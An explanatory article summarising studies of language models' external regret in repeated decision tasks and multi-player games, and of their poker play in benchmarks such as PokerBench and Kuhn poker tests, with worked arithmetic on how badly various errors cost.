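*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the external regret of language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the basic test, a model repeatedly assigns probabilities to two actions, and each action then receives a loss between 0 and 10. The model sees both actions' losses from all earlier rounds, but nobody tells it to minimize regret.

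In most of these tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round fell. GPT-4 sometimes did better than two standard learning algorithms. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only the running total of each action's losses. Park and colleagues estimated the power of the number of rounds at which total regret grew:

| How the losses were generated | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularized-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
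|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Normal random | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Regular waves | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

When the number of rounds grows tenfold, regret grows about sevenfold with a power of 0.85 and about fourfold with a power of 0.60. By this measure, GPT-4o was learning, but more slowly than either algorithm.

A finite test cannot show that average regret will reach zero. Park and colleagues looked for a falling average and an estimated power below 1. A player whose total regret after t rounds is t + 1 would meet both conditions, even though their average regret never drops below 1 per round.

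The models did badly when the losses responded to their choices. In one test, the action the model was more likely to choose received a loss of 10 and the other received 0. A player who always commits fully to one action loses 10 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so regret is at least 5 per round. Randomizing evenly would have avoided this. Over 20 repetitions, there was no convincing evidence that average regret was falling towards zero for either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Both also failed when the better action alternated and the losses were slightly noisy, although GPT-4 had easily spotted an exact alternation.

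Park and colleagues also had models play each other in six kinds of two-player game and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Regret was again mostly low, and often lower than the learning algorithms achieved. But two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma have no external regret, so a low score doesn't mean the models earned much.

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. A follow-up, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), studies how to train very small models to keep external or swap regret low. Other recent work scores poker play by winnings or by the quality of individual decisions.

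*PokerBench* (2025) scores models on how well they find the optimal decision, and reports that models with higher scores also did better in simulations of over 50,000 hands. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) measures winnings against conventional poker programs, and finds that most of the models it tested, especially the smaller ones, did worse than those programs. Each match had only 100 games, so the pattern across matches is more reliable than any single match. If results vary from hand to hand as much as Bowling and colleagues assume for limit hold'em, the margin of error for one match is about one big blind per hand, more than twice the exploitability of Hyperborean 2009.

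Counting obvious errors has a different weakness, which appears in the Kuhn poker results of *Skill Issue* (2026). In this game, two players each put in one chip, receive one of three cards (jack, queen or king), and may bet one more. When facing a bet with the king, a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, folded at most 2 per cent of the time in any language tested. Folding the best card turns a certain gain of two chips into a loss of one, so this error loses at most 0.06 chips per decision on average.

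The model also bet with the queen between 42 and 63 per cent of the time. Against an opponent who checks every hand, folds a jack to any bet and calls with a king, this bet would win nothing extra from a jack and lose an extra chip to a king, for an average loss of half a chip. Even at the lowest betting rate, the model would lose about 0.2 chips per decision with the queen, over three times as much as it loses by folding kings.
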